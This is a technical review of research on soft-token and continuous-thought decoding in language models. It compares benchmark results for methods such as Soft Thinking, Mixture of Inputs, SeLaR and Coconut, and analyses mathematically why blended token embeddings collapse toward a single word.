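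$$\tilde{e} = \sum_k p_k\, e_k$$

If the model gives "multiply" a probability of 0.6 and "add" 0.4, its next input is 0.6 times the first embedding plus 0.4 times the second. In practice, the program keeps only the 10 or 15 most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities so they add up to 1. The program uses ordinary sampling again for the final answer.

The hope is that the model will follow several lines of reasoning at once. To get the exact probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$, one would have to run the model on every possible next token and average the results. Soft Thinking replaces those runs with one:

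$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_k p_k\, p(y \mid x, k) \approx p\Big(y \,\Big|\, x, \sum_k p_k\, e_k\Big)$$

This is a linear approximation, and the method repeats it at every step. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.9 after "multiply" and 0.1 after "add", and the blend weights the two words 0.6 and 0.4. The exact average is 0.58, but if the model treats the blend as "multiply", the approximation gives 0.9. The approximation can therefore fail badly when the two words lead to different answers. Whether a model explores several paths depends on how it processes blends, so the formula can't show that it does.

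After many soft tokens, a model can start repeating itself until it reaches its length limit. Zhang and colleagues added a rule called Cold Stop, which ends the reasoning once the entropy of the model's predictions has stayed below a threshold for a set number of steps.

### Gains that other groups didn't find

Zhang and colleagues reported that Soft Thinking raised the average score of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, from 83.84% to 86.32% on four maths and science benchmarks. Two other models gained 1.71 and 1.11 points. The average length of correct solutions fell by up to 22.4%. Gains on coding benchmarks were less than one point.

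These results use the best of several settings for Cold Stop. AIME 2024 has only 30 maths competition problems, so QwQ's 83.33% with Soft Thinking is one more correct answer than its 80.00% with greedy decoding. Without Cold Stop, Soft Thinking scored 73.33%, below the 76.88% for ordinary sampling. Much of the gain on this benchmark therefore depended on when the model stopped reasoning.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested the method on three models and eight benchmarks in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, and found that it lowered each model's average score. The table also includes two versions of the method with added randomness.

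| Average score (%) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B | Skywork-OR1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 78.50 | 82.35 | 82.99 |
| Greedy decoding | 71.57 | 82.64 | 76.85 |
| Soft Thinking | 72.13 | 80.06 | 79.21 |
| Soft Thinking, Dirichlet noise | 78.36 | 81.39 | 83.12 |
| Soft Thinking, Gumbel noise | 79.55 | 83.04 | 83.41 |

Three of these published averages don't match the individual scores. Recalculating them gives 71.50 for plain Soft Thinking with the DeepSeek model, 83.63 for Gumbel noise with QwQ, and 84.62 for Gumbel noise with Skywork. The direction of each comparison with ordinary sampling stays the same.

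For the DeepSeek model, the two papers report almost identical scores for ordinary sampling on five of the benchmarks they share, so their results differ mainly in the soft runs. On AIME 2024, for example, Soft Thinking scored 76.66% in the original paper and 62.00% in Wu and colleagues' paper. Wu and colleagues used the original code but describe no Cold Stop, which may explain part of the gap. Their QwQ scores are close to the original paper's scores without Cold Stop, at 76.67% versus 73.33% on AIME 2024 and 57.71% versus 56.98% on LiveCodeBench.

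But the stopping rule can't be the whole explanation. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues ran QwQ with Cold Stop and still found no gain. The model scored about 76% on AIME 2024 with soft tokens and 77.3% with ordinary ones, and about 97% on the easier MATH500 with both. They suspect that numerical precision explains the difference from the original results.

### What the second word contributes

Wu and colleagues proposed that models are single-threaded, meaning that the word with the largest weight in a soft token determines what comes next. They ran Soft Thinking with QwQ-32B on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 and collected its predictions at nearly a million steps. To see which word mattered, they compared the model's predictions when given the soft token, its most probable word alone, and its second most probable word alone.

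They measured the differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions with no token in common. The divergence between the soft token's prediction and the top word's was concentrated near 0, while the divergence between the soft token's prediction and the second word's was often close to 1 bit.

A model that preserved blends perfectly could produce the same pattern. Suppose a soft token is 97% one word and 3% another, and the two words lead to completely different predictions. The weighted average of those predictions would differ from the first word's prediction by about 0.02 bits and from the second's by 0.90. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the figures would be 0.24 and 0.40. The match with the top word is therefore evidence of collapse only where the second word had substantial weight.

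Wu and colleagues also tested fairly balanced blends, setting the weights by hand to 0.6 and 0.4 at steps where the top two words led to very different predictions. At each layer, they used the logit lens to list the blend's top ten tokens, then counted how many of each single word's top five tokens were among them. Both counts rose during the first two or three layers. After that, the first word's count climbed to all five, while the second word's count fell but stayed above zero because the two words' predictions share some tokens.

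This is much better evidence that one word wins, but weaker evidence that the model briefly followed both paths, because the logit lens is least reliable in the earliest layers. The test also doesn't show why the first word won. That word had the larger weight, but the model had also found it more likely in that context, so it may have won because it fit the text better. Giving the less likely word the weight of 0.6 would separate the two explanations.

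If soft tokens behave like their top word, Soft Thinking should resemble greedy decoding. Wu and colleagues joined the top word from each step and found that the resulting text overlapped with the greedy text much more than sampled text did. They call this the "Greedy Pitfall", since always following the most confident path tends to produce generic and repetitive reasoning. The overlap shrank as the reasoning got longer, so the lower-ranked words did sometimes affect later steps.

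The DeepSeek scores fit well with the idea that Soft Thinking behaves like greedy decoding, since the two methods scored 72.1% and 71.6%. QwQ scored lowest with Soft Thinking but slightly higher with greedy decoding than with sampling, so greediness doesn't explain its results. The unfamiliar inputs may have harmed QwQ's reasoning in some other way.

### Putting the randomness back

If Soft Thinking loses accuracy because it removes the random draw, restoring some randomness should help. Stochastic Soft Thinking, which Wu and colleagues propose, keeps the blend but changes its weights at random. The more successful version uses the Gumbel-Softmax formula:

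$$y_i = \frac{e^{(g_i + \log \pi_i)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{(g_k + \log \pi_k)/\tau}}$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the model's probability for token $i$, $g_i$ is random noise, and $\tau$ controls how evenly the weights spread. Suppose two words have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the noise is 0.2 for the first and 1.1 for the second. With $\tau = 0.5$, the value used in the experiments, the weights become 0.27 and 0.73, so the less likely word has the larger weight in the blend.

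The noise is distributed so that each word gets the largest weight exactly as often as ordinary sampling would choose it. The method therefore amounts to sampling a word as usual and mixing in some of the others. The alternative, Dirichlet noise, didn't combine the two properties as well. Depending on its setting, it produced either nearly single words or blends very close to the original.

With Gumbel noise, the published averages are 0.4 to 1.1 points above ordinary sampling. Most of the DeepSeek model's improvement, from 72.1% to 79.6%, only recovers what plain Soft Thinking had lost. The remaining gain might mean that the extra words carry useful information, but it is small, and Wu and colleagues chose the noise settings after trying several. They also found that Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters solved more MATH500 problems with this method than with ordinary sampling,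 given the same number of attempts.

None of these gains requires the model to follow several paths at once, because random choices let it try different paths on different attempts, as ordinary sampling does. *SofT-GRPO* (2025), which combines the Gumbel method with reinforcement learning, still describes soft tokens as exploring paths in parallel. *CoTS* (2026) keeps a sampled word in the input more directly, by averaging its embedding with the soft token. It does this because, according to the paper, repeated soft tokens can make an untrained model's output unstable or repetitive.

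### When the blend is almost one word

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues looked for signs of blending inside QwQ-32B. Every 50 steps, they applied the logit lens at five layers and measured the entropy of the resulting token distributions. The entropy curves for Soft Thinking and ordinary greedy decoding were nearly identical, and both fell close to zero at the last layer. They argued that a model considering more possibilities at once should have had higher entropy before the last layer.

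The two methods could produce different reasoning, so the researchers then changed only one input at a time. At selected steps, they replaced the current soft token with its most probable word and left the earlier soft tokens in place. The model's internal vectors hardly changed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996.

Most of that similarity could have been there from the start. The blending weights had an average entropy of 0.18 nats, about the same as two words weighted 0.955 and 0.045. If those words' embeddings had equal length and were at right angles, the blend would have a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the heavier word before the network processed it. The final similarity of 0.996 would then not be evidence of collapse.

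But the same average could come from very different steps. If three steps in four had a single word and the fourth had an even blend of two, the average entropy would be 0.17 nats. The average similarity at the input would be about 0.93, and a later value of 0.996 would suggest that the network had pulled the blends towards one word. The standard deviation of the entropy, 0.34 nats, is almost twice the mean, so the steps did vary a lot. Reporting the similarity separately for the most blended steps would help settle whether the network pulls blends towards one word.

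Even the more balanced blends often mixed only punctuation marks, such as "(" and "{", so a model that drops one of them hasn't abandoned a line of reasoning.

In the single-token comparison, the logit lens showed the difference between the soft and ordinary predictions almost vanishing in the middle layers, then growing again at the last layer. If the internal vectors had become identical in the middle layers, they would have stayed identical, because everything else in the input was the same. So some of the difference must have survived, either too small to matter until later layers amplified it or in a form the logit lens couldn't read.

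To rule out the uneven weights as the cause, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues repeated the tests with equal weights on the top 3, 10 or 15 tokens. Again, the entropy curves matched those of ordinary decoding, and the predictions in the middle layers were close to those for the top word alone. QwQ still solved 94% of the MATH500 problems with equal weights on three tokens at every step. Since the weights no longer favoured any word, it probably used the surrounding text to identify the one that belonged there.

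This doesn't work for every blend. When Zhang and colleagues fed QwQ a plain average of the top five embeddings, it solved only two of the 30 AIME 2024 problems (6.66%). A plain average gives unlikely words as much weight as the right one, which can destroy the reasoning instead of keeping several paths open.

### Equal blends in Pythia-1B

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that pretraining causes the collapse, because it rewards models for predicting a single next token. They gave Pythia-1B equal blends of tokens picked at random from its vocabulary. The entropy of the logit-lens predictions fell sharply in the last layers, however many tokens they mixed. In a copy of the model with random weights, the entropy stayed near its maximum.

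They then ran the test on versions of Pythia-1B saved during pretraining. The final entropy was near its maximum at the start of pretraining and declined gradually as the model trained on more text.

However, as with the two meanings of "bank", low output entropy doesn't show that one word in the blend has replaced the others. A model given an equal blend of "cats" and "dogs" could confidently predict a full stop and still encode both animals.

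Pretraining should also lower the entropy after a single ordinary word. An untrained network gives every token roughly the same probability whatever its input, and training teaches it to favour some over others. To show that blends collapse, the researchers would have to find that the entropy after a blend is lower than the entropy of an average of the separate predictions, or identify the surviving word.

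These findings should also be kept apart because they concern different layers. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues place the collapse in QwQ within the first few layers, but in Pythia the entropy falls in the last ones. The late drop may only reflect the model narrowing its next-token prediction as usual, which would happen whether or not it had already lost part of the blend.

### Blends that partly survive

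In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) gave models inputs partway between the embeddings of two words. As the input moved from "apples" to "bananas", the answers shifted smoothly, whereas a model that treated every blend as the nearer word would have switched abruptly. Several models called the in-between fruit green, but this may not be a new meaning created by the blend, since some apples are green.

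In *Superposed Decoding*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2024) used blends to write three short drafts in one run of Llama-2-7B. At each step, they averaged the embeddings of the drafts' latest words, weighted by how likely each draft was. A separate model based on counts of short word sequences then helped decide which next word belonged to which draft. This produced usable text, such as three endings to a sentence about the Titanic in which the ship "struck" or "hit" an iceberg.

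Shen's team also compared the network's output for the blend with the weighted sum of its outputs for the separate words. The average cosine similarity stayed at or above 0.6 for ten steps. This isn't a strict test of preservation, because a model that kept only one of three equally weighted words could score 0.58 even if the three words' outputs were at right angles to each other. Outputs for similar drafts probably point in similar directions, which would raise the score further. The drafts also shared most of their wording, so the same next word often suited all of them.

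A model can also combine the predictions for blended words in ways other than averaging them or choosing one. Suppose a model gives three continuations probabilities of 0.80, 0.01 and 0.19 after one word, and 0.01, 0.80 and 0.19 after another. An equal average is 0.405, 0.405 and 0.19. Multiplying the probabilities, taking square roots and rescaling instead gives about 0.24, 0.24 and 0.52. The third continuation now ranks first because it had a moderate probability after both words, although it was not the most likely after either.

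*Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu, 2026) reports a similar result in four pretrained models that fill in many missing words at once instead of writing from left to right. In all four, the predictions after soft tokens were closer to the multiplied version than to the average. In LLaDA, one of the four, the divergence was 0.04 from the multiplied version and 0.21 from the average. These models work differently from QwQ and Pythia, but the result shows that a blend can affect the output without preserving the original uncertainty.

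Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, blended three words for things with obvious colours, such as blood, grass and sky, and asked the model what colour the result was. The colours in the answer show which words survived. With half the weight on the red thing and a quarter on each of the others, a model that kept the blend would answer 50% red, 25% green and 25% blue. Averaged over six sets of words and ten wordings of the question, the answer was 99.5% red.

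## Why do blends collapse, and what would preserve them?

Blends collapse for at least two reasons. The layers of a trained model pull a blended input towards one of its words, and when a program turns the model's prediction into the next blend, it can magnify whatever imbalance is left. Backour studied the two effects separately, and either can destroy a blend without the other. Some methods improve accuracy without retraining the model, but the ones with the steadiest gains put nearly all the weight on one sampled word, so they don't preserve blends.

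### What the layers do to a blend

In the test with blood, grass and sky, a blend that was half blood produced the answer "red" with 99.5% probability. Backour repeated the test with 325 weightings in two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B. In both models, most blends gave almost purely one colour, and the answer switched abruptly at narrow borders. If the models had kept the blend, the answer would have shifted gradually as the weights changed.

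The question requires a one-word answer, so a model could answer "red" while its internal state still partly encoded "grass". Backour therefore also measured the internal vectors, using blends of two words.

The recovered weight $\alpha(w)$ is the position of a blend's vector along the line between the pure words' vectors, where $w$ is the first word's weight in the blend. It is 0 at the second word and 1 at the first. Gurnee and colleagues used the same measure for blended country names. Suppose the first word's vector is (10, 0), the second word's is (0, 0), and an even blend gives (8, 3). Then $\alpha$ is 0.8, although $w$ is 0.5. The 3 doesn't affect $\alpha$ because it is at right angles to the line. Marro and colleagues argue that pretrained models give in-between embeddings a meaning distinct from both words. $\alpha$ would not measure any part of that meaning that lies off the line.

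Backour's CALIB score turns the average error into one number:

$$\mathrm{CALIB} = 1 - \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_w\big[\,|\alpha(w) - w|\,\big]$$

The constant $Z$ scales the score so that perfect preservation gets 1 and an abrupt switch from one word to the other at $w = 0.5$ gets 0. If the weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the abrupt switch has an average error of 0.25, so a score of 0.332 corresponds to an average error of about 0.17.

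The test used 1,000 questions about properties such as speed, temperature and weight. One asks whether a blend of "lead" and "feather" is heavy or light. Backour kept only questions for which each pure word led to the expected answer with a probability of at least one half. To separate the effect of training from that of the architecture, the experiment included five copies of each network with random weights. These are the scores at the last layer:

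| Model | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.632 | 0.818 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.506 | 0.780 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.332 | 0.732 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.249 | 0.730 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.130 | 0.611 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.475 | 0.765 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.227 | 0.581 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.160 | 0.569 |

Larger models preserved blends worse. The random networks also got worse with size, so the architecture explains part of the decline. But the gap between random and trained Qwen models grew from 0.19 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.48 at 27 billion, which the architecture alone can't explain.

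A low score shows that a model distorts the blend, but the information may still be there. If $\alpha$ is 0.02 for a weight of 0.3 and 0.05 for a weight of 0.4, both states are close to the second word, but a later layer could still distinguish them. This may have happened in Gemma-4-E4B, where the score fell to 0.385 a quarter of the way through the layers and then partly recovered, ending at 0.475. The recovery suggests that the early layers shrank the differences between blends without erasing them. In Qwen3.5-4B, the score fell throughout the layers.

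Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found a similar effect of training with a different kind of blend. They took the residual stream vectors from two unrelated passages after the first layer, moved from one vector to the other in small steps, and measured how much the last layer's output changed. In networks with random weights, the output changed almost in proportion to the distance moved. In trained networks, it hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. The jump was sharper with more training and in larger models. The results were similar in several other model families, though not in Gemma, whose newer versions do collapse blends in Backour's tests.

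Blends of similar things may survive better. When Janiak and colleagues moved between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", a small model's output changed gradually.

Training may favour collapse because every position in ordinary text holds exactly one token. A network that stores many features in overlapping directions also has to suppress interference between them, and the same suppression could remove the word with less weight in a blend. That would connect the two senses of superposition, because suppressing interference between features would also make it harder to hold several alternatives at once. None of these experiments tests whether this is the cause.

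### Averaging logits is not averaging predictions

Suppose a network did carry a blend perfectly to its last layer, so that the final vector was the weighted average of the vectors for words A and B. The logits would then be weighted averages too, because the unembedding step is linear. But softmax exponentiates the logits, which turns the weighted sum into a weighted product of the two predictions $q_A$ and $q_B$:

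$$q_w(y) \propto q_A(y)^{w}\, q_B(y)^{1-w}$$

This is a geometric mixture. To keep both words open in the right proportions, the model would need the arithmetic mixture, $w\,q_A(y) + (1-w)\,q_B(y)$.

If the next word is "yes" with a probability of 0.9 after A and 0.2 after B, an even arithmetic mixture gives "yes" a probability of 0.55. An even geometric mixture takes $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.2} = 0.42$ for "yes" and $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.8} = 0.28$ for "no", then rescales them to 0.60 and 0.40. Kawamura and colleagues found this kind of multiplication in models that fill in missing words.

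A single error of 0.05 hardly matters, but a method like Soft Thinking uses each prediction as the next input, so the distortion repeats at every step.

### What happens when the blend is fed back

To follow the repeated distortion, Backour reduces the vocabulary to two tokens, A and B. Let $w$ be the current weight on A, and let $u = 2w - 1$, which is 1 for pure A, 0 for an even blend and −1 for pure B. After pure A, the model's log-odds for A over B as the next token are $\Delta_A$. After pure B they are $\Delta_B$. If the logits average perfectly, the log-odds after a blend are

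$$w\,\Delta_A + (1-w)\,\Delta_B = \underbrace{\frac{\Delta_A + \Delta_B}{2}}_{b} + \underbrace{\frac{\Delta_A - \Delta_B}{2}}_{L}\,u$$

Turning the log-odds back into a weight gives the next value of $u$:

$$u_{\text{next}} = \tanh\left(\frac{b + Lu}{2}\right)$$

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that stays between −1 and 1.

The coupling $L$ measures how much the next prediction depends on which word came before. If A and B are each followed by themselves with a probability of 98.2%, $L$ is 4. If that probability is 73.1%, $L$ is 1. The field $b$ measures the preference that both words share. It is positive if, on balance, they make A more likely than B to come next, and it is 0 in both examples.

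With $b = 0$, repeated steps change the blend as follows (weight on A / weight on B):

| Step | $L = 4$ | $L = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55/45 | 70/30 |
| 1 | 60/40 | 60/40 |
| 2 | 69/31 | 55/45 |
| 3 | 82/18 | 52/48 |
| 4 | 93/7 | 51/49 |
| 5 | 97/3 | 51/49 |
| 6 | 98/2 | 50/50 |

The outcome depends on whether $L$ is above or below 2. When $u$ is small, $\tanh(Lu/2)$ is close to $Lu/2$, so each step multiplies the imbalance by about $L/2$. The same equation describes a simple model of a magnet, where strong coupling between atoms aligns them in one direction and weak coupling leaves no overall direction.

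When $L$ is 4, the blend does become close to a single word, but it is whichever word started ahead. The calculation doesn't take into account which word leads to the better answer. A might have started at 55% only because of how someone phrased the question, and it would still end at 98%. An ideal predictor would stay at 55/45 until new evidence arrived. The feedback is more like the predictor that became overconfident by counting the same coin flip twice.

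A strong enough field can reverse the majority. With $L = 4$ and $b = -1$, a 55/45 blend becomes 35/65 after one step, and B goes on to dominate. B doesn't necessarily have better support, because it could be a more common word after either input.

When $L$ is 1, blends of 70/30 and 30/70 both end at 50/50, so the final state no longer shows which word was ahead, even though the ambiguity hasn't been resolved. Entropy would be misleading here because it rises from 0.88 bits to 1 bit, the maximum for two words. A researcher who took high entropy as a sign that both alternatives had survived would mistake this loss of information for perfect preservation.

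Setting $L$ to exactly 2 slows the loss but doesn't stop it: a 70/30 blend still drifts to about 58/42 after 50 steps. No constant value of $L$ keeps every blend at its starting ratio.

In a language model, $L$ changes with every new word. Backour proves that the initial majority still wins if $b$ is 0 and $L$ stays above some fixed value greater than 2. If $L$ stays between 0 and some fixed value below 2, the influence of the starting weights dies away. A lasting field can then hold the blend away from 50/50, but the blend's position reflects the context rather than the starting weights.

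### Which side of the threshold language models are on

To measure $L$, Backour ran Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B separately on the two pure words from each of the 1,000 questions. The most probable next words from the two runs formed the next pair, and this repeated for 50 steps. The blend was only a weighted average of the two runs' logits, so the layers could not distort it.

In both models, the median $L$ was above 2 at most steps and $b$ was much smaller. Blends that started slightly above or below 50/50 quickly moved to opposite sides. The feedback alone was therefore enough to make one word take over.

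A higher temperature weakens the coupling, because dividing the logits by a temperature $\tau$ before feeding the result back also divides $L$ by $\tau$. Backour started blends at 75/25 and 25/75 and tried a range of temperatures. At low temperatures the two blends went to opposite ends, and at high ones they merged at 50/50. The change happened close to an effective $L$ of 2. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the test reused the measured values of $L$ in the same equation instead of running the models again. It does show that the threshold is still a useful guide when $L$ varies from step to step, and that raising the temperature keeps blends from collapsing to one end but erases their original proportions.

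The equation tracks only the fed-back weights in the latest input. Even after these fade to 50/50, earlier positions may still encode the original blend, and a transformer can read those positions through attention. This influence would appear in $b$, because it affects the predictions after both words.

These results come from a single-author preprint of September 2026. It covers two model families and, apart from the colour test, only blends of two words. Janiak's and Gurnee's teams found similar jumps in other models, which strengthens the evidence that trained layers distort blends. The measurements of $L$ don't yet have comparable support.

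### How much a correction would need to know

A program could try to adjust each blend before feeding it back into the model, so that the model's distortion cancelled the adjustment. Backour examines how much information about the context such a program would need. A blend of $K$ words has $K - 1$ independent ratios between its weights. If small changes in the context can shift all of these ratios independently, the program needs at least $K - 1$ numbers describing the context.

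With ten words, for example, the context could push the blend in nine independent directions. A program with only three numbers describing the context could respond to at most three of them, so some shifts would go uncorrected even if the program had to preserve only one particular blend.

The bound assumes that the context can push in all those directions, which Backour didn't measure. The requirement is also small. Soft Thinking blends 10 or 15 words, so the minimum would be 9 or 14 numbers, far fewer than a model's internal vector contains. The more practical consequence is that one fixed adjustment, such as a higher temperature, can't work in every context.

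Exact preservation is also sometimes the wrong goal. If a step of reasoning uncovers evidence against an alternative, that alternative's weight should fall. A good correction would remove the changes caused by the feedback and keep those caused by evidence. The theorem covers only the simpler task of keeping the weights constant.

### Mixture of Inputs

Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling*, propose a method called Mixture of Inputs. The program samples a token as usual and then mixes in some of the distribution that the token came from. Token $i$ gets the weight

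$$w_i = \frac{H p_i + (\beta + 1 - H)\,y_i}{\beta + 1}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, $y_i$ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for all others, and $\beta$ is an adjustable setting. $H$ is the entropy of the distribution divided by the largest entropy the vocabulary allows.

That maximum is so large that the method hardly blends. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, it is about 17.2 bits. If two words are tied at 50% each, the entropy is 1 bit, so $H$ is only 0.058. With $\beta = 1$, the randomly sampled word gets a weight of 98.5% and the other gets 1.5%.

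Zhuang and colleagues tested the method on four models and four benchmarks, which covered maths, arithmetic puzzles, science questions and coding. It raised 15 of the 16 scores, and the average gain across all 16 was 1.8 points. Feeding back the whole distribution without the sampled token usually hurt performance. It cut QwQ-32B's average score from 72.9% to 61.0%, although it slightly helped Gemma-3-27B.

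Some of the gain from Mixture of Inputs may come from tuning. On two benchmarks, the paper reports the best of 12 combinations of settings for ordinary sampling but the best of 72 for Mixture of Inputs, which also has the setting $\beta$. The average gain was 2.3 points on those benchmarks and 1.3 points on the other two, which used settings fixed in advance.

The method made no clear difference in an outside test on stories. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, applied it to Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy at judging whether a story contained a plot hole rose from 57.3% to 58.1%, less than the standard error of either figure. The score for planning a book's next chapter fell slightly. They note that such methods usually help only when the model is already good at the task, and 57% is close to guessing.

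### Pushing the blend away from the top word

SeLaR, short for Selective Latent Reasoning, tries to stop the most probable word from taking over. Fu and Luo (2026), in *SeLaR*, use ordinary sampled tokens when the model is confident and blends when it isn't. To decide, the program takes the three most probable tokens and divides the entropy of their rescaled probabilities by its maximum, $\log 3$. If the result $\bar{H}$ is above a threshold, it averages the three embeddings into a blend $e$ and pushes the blend away from the top word's embedding:

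$$\tilde{e} = e + \bar{H}\,(e - e_{\text{top}})$$

The push can reverse the order of the words. If two words have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the third is negligible, $\bar{H}$ is 0.61 and the weights become 0.35 and 0.65. If the first two are almost tied, the weights become about 0.18 and 0.82. When all three are nearly equal, the top word gets a weight of about −1/3. SeLaR therefore exaggerates the alternatives to counteract the model's tendency to drop them, so it doesn't preserve the model's uncertainty.

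Fu and Luo checked whether both words then persisted inside the network. At 200 uncertain steps in Qwen3-8B, they used the logit lens to compare the top ten tokens for the blend with the top ten for each of its two leading words alone. Without the push, the overlap in the deep layers was about 73% with the first word's list and 40% with the second's. With the push, the overlap was about 55% and 60%. They concluded that several lines of reasoning coexisted.

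The averages are also compatible with collapse at every step. Suppose the network followed only the first word at 43% of the steps, with overlaps of 73% for the first word and 40% for the second, and only the second word at the other 57%, with those figures reversed. The average overlaps would be 54% and 59%, almost exactly the reported averages. Reporting the overlaps for each step would show whether both words persisted at the same step.

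The benchmark results also conflict. Fu and Luo found that SeLaR beat ordinary sampling on every model they tried, but when *CoTS* tested SeLaR on newer models for comparison, it did much worse than sampling. The two papers used slightly different benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Model | Tested in | Ordinary sampling (%) | SeLaR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | SeLaR | 60.96 | 61.71 |
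| Qwen3-8B | SeLaR | 79.68 | 83.56 |
| Qwen3-32B | SeLaR | 82.38 | 84.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | CoTS | 71.82 | 58.78 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | CoTS | 76.27 | 65.15 |
| Gemma-4-12B | CoTS | 81.85 | 77.15 |

The original gains depend heavily on the threshold. Fu and Luo used whichever threshold scored highest on each benchmark. With the best single threshold for all five benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 80.86%, which reduces the gain over sampling from 3.9 points to 1.2. Their largest improvement, on the AIME 2025 maths problems, was four more correct answers out of 30. Without the push, SeLaR scored 75.74%, below ordinary sampling, so blending at uncertain steps didn't help by itself.

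In the rerun, greedy decoding with Gemma-4-12B scored 18.7% on GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice test on which guessing would give 25%. Something other than poor reasoning, such as unfinished answers, must have lowered that score, and the same problem may have affected other methods in the rerun.

CoTS itself, which mixes a soft token into the sampled one, scored 5 to 6 points above ordinary sampling on all three models. The soft token's share is $p_2/(p_1 + p_2)$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely words, so it cannot exceed one half. On Qwen3.5-9B it averaged 4%. Letting the share rise to 100% in a tie lowered the average score from 81.5% to 78.5%. As with Mixture of Inputs, the best results came from inputs made up almost entirely of a single word.

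Backour interprets Mixture of Inputs and SeLaR as attempts to keep $L$ low without letting the blend fade, but didn't test either method. Both calculate their adjustment from the predicted probabilities, and Mixture of Inputs also uses a random draw. Neither uses separate information about how the context will distort a particular blend, which Backour argues is generally needed to preserve the blend exactly.

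Another option is to skip the softmax, which converts the model's state into word probabilities between steps. A method called Coconut does this by feeding the final internal vector straight back as the next input. Zhuang and colleagues also tried feeding internal vectors back to their pretrained models, but the models couldn't use them without retraining.

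## Can a model be trained to carry alternatives until it answers?

Training can produce a model whose internal state holds several branches of a search at once, most clearly in small transformers trained from scratch on artificial puzzles. When researchers fine-tune an existing language model on such puzzles, it instead learns to find the answer in a single forward pass and barely uses the states meant to hold the branches.

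### How Coconut works

Written reasoning forces a choice at every step, because the program picks one token and feeds only that token back. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed this choice with Coconut (short for Chain of Continuous Thought), which uses the last layer's vector at the newest position as the next input embedding:

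$$e_{t+1} = h_t^{(L)}$$

Each vector fed back in this way is called a continuous thought. After a fixed number of thoughts, the program inserts a marker and the model goes back to writing tokens. There is no softmax between thoughts, so the feedback threshold Backour calculated doesn't directly apply.

A pretrained model has never received its own final vectors as input, so Hao and colleagues train it in stages. It first learns from complete written solutions. Then a continuous thought replaces the first written step, two thoughts replace the first two steps, and so on until only the question, the thoughts and the answer remain. The loss counts only the remaining text, so a thought doesn't have to encode the step it replaced, and training reinforces whatever helps the model predict the rest.

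Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on ProsQA, a set of puzzles they designed to require search. Each puzzle lists facts about made-up categories, such as "every dax is a wug", and the model must decide which of two categories someone belongs to. The facts form a graph with an arrow from each category to the ones that contain it, and the solution is a path of up to six arrows.

Hao and colleagues made a fine-tuned GPT-2 switch back to writing early to see what a thought contained. In a puzzle about Alex, four categories were one step away from him. After one thought, the model gave the highest probability, 0.33, to "lempus". After two thoughts, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which follows from "grimpus", another of the four, and not from "lempus". The researchers interpret this as breadth-first search, which examines everything one step away, then everything two steps away, instead of following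 one path to its end.

The example shows that the model hadn't committed to "lempus", but it doesn't show that the first thought kept "grimpus" available. The model can attend to the whole puzzle again when it computes the second thought, so it could have found "rorpus" without using anything stored in the first.

Their own comparisons also suggest that the thoughts contributed little on ProsQA:

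| Training method | ProsQA (%) | GSM8k maths problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 77.5 | 42.9 |
| Answer only | 76.7 | 16.5 |
| Coconut | 97.0 | 34.1 |
| Same stages, with a fixed pause token in place of each thought | 96.6 | 24.1 |
| Same stages, with nothing in place of the thoughts | 95.5 | 21.6 |
| Thoughts without the stages | 76.1 | 14.4 |

Nearly all of the gain on ProsQA came from gradually removing the written steps. The thoughts helped more on GSM8k, although written reasoning still scored higher there. When Hao and colleagues decoded the first thought in a maths problem, they found intermediate results of the calculation. These are steps towards one answer, so they aren't evidence of competing alternatives.

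### A network that follows every branch

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that continuous thoughts can carry out a breadth-first search. They chose the weights of a two-layer transformer by hand. Its input lists the arrows of a graph, two candidate nodes and a starting node, and exactly one of the candidates can be reached from the start. If $V_c$ is the set of nodes reachable in at most $c$ steps, and $u_v$ is the embedding of node $v$, then thought $c$ is

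$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

The embeddings are at right angles and have length 1, so dividing by the square root gives every thought a length of 1.

An example graph has nodes R, A, B, C and D and the arrows R→A, R→B, B→C and D→A. The search starts at R, and the candidates are C and D.

| Thought | R | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
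| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

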